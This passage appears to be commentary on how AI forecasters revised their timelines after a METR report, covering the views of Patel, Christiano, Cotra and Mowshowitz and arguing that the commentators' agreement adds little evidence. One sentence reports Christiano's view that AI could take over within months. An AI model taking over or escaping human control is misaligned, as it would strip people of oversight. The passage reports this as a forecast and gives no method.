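Several well-known commentators moved their dates earlier after METR's report, and Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Dwarkesh Patel, who had stressed how slowly AI was becoming useful, now expected superintelligence by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Cotra found that a naive extrapolation gave superintelligence within a year, and thought METR's report implied much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected.

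Mowshowitz changed his own forecast only slightly because he already believed what the companies were saying. He put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than Lifland and colleagues did, and said he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Tadepalli made a related complaint, that people's reactions were suspiciously one-sided.

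These commentators follow one another's work closely and were all responding to the same METR report, so their agreement adds little evidence. A better test would be whether the forecasters who expect AGI latest change their dates in response to the report. LEAP's most recent published dates for AGI are from the spring of 2026, before its experts could have seen METR's findings. Schwarz's forecast of 2031 and the Metaculus median of November 2030 also predate the report.
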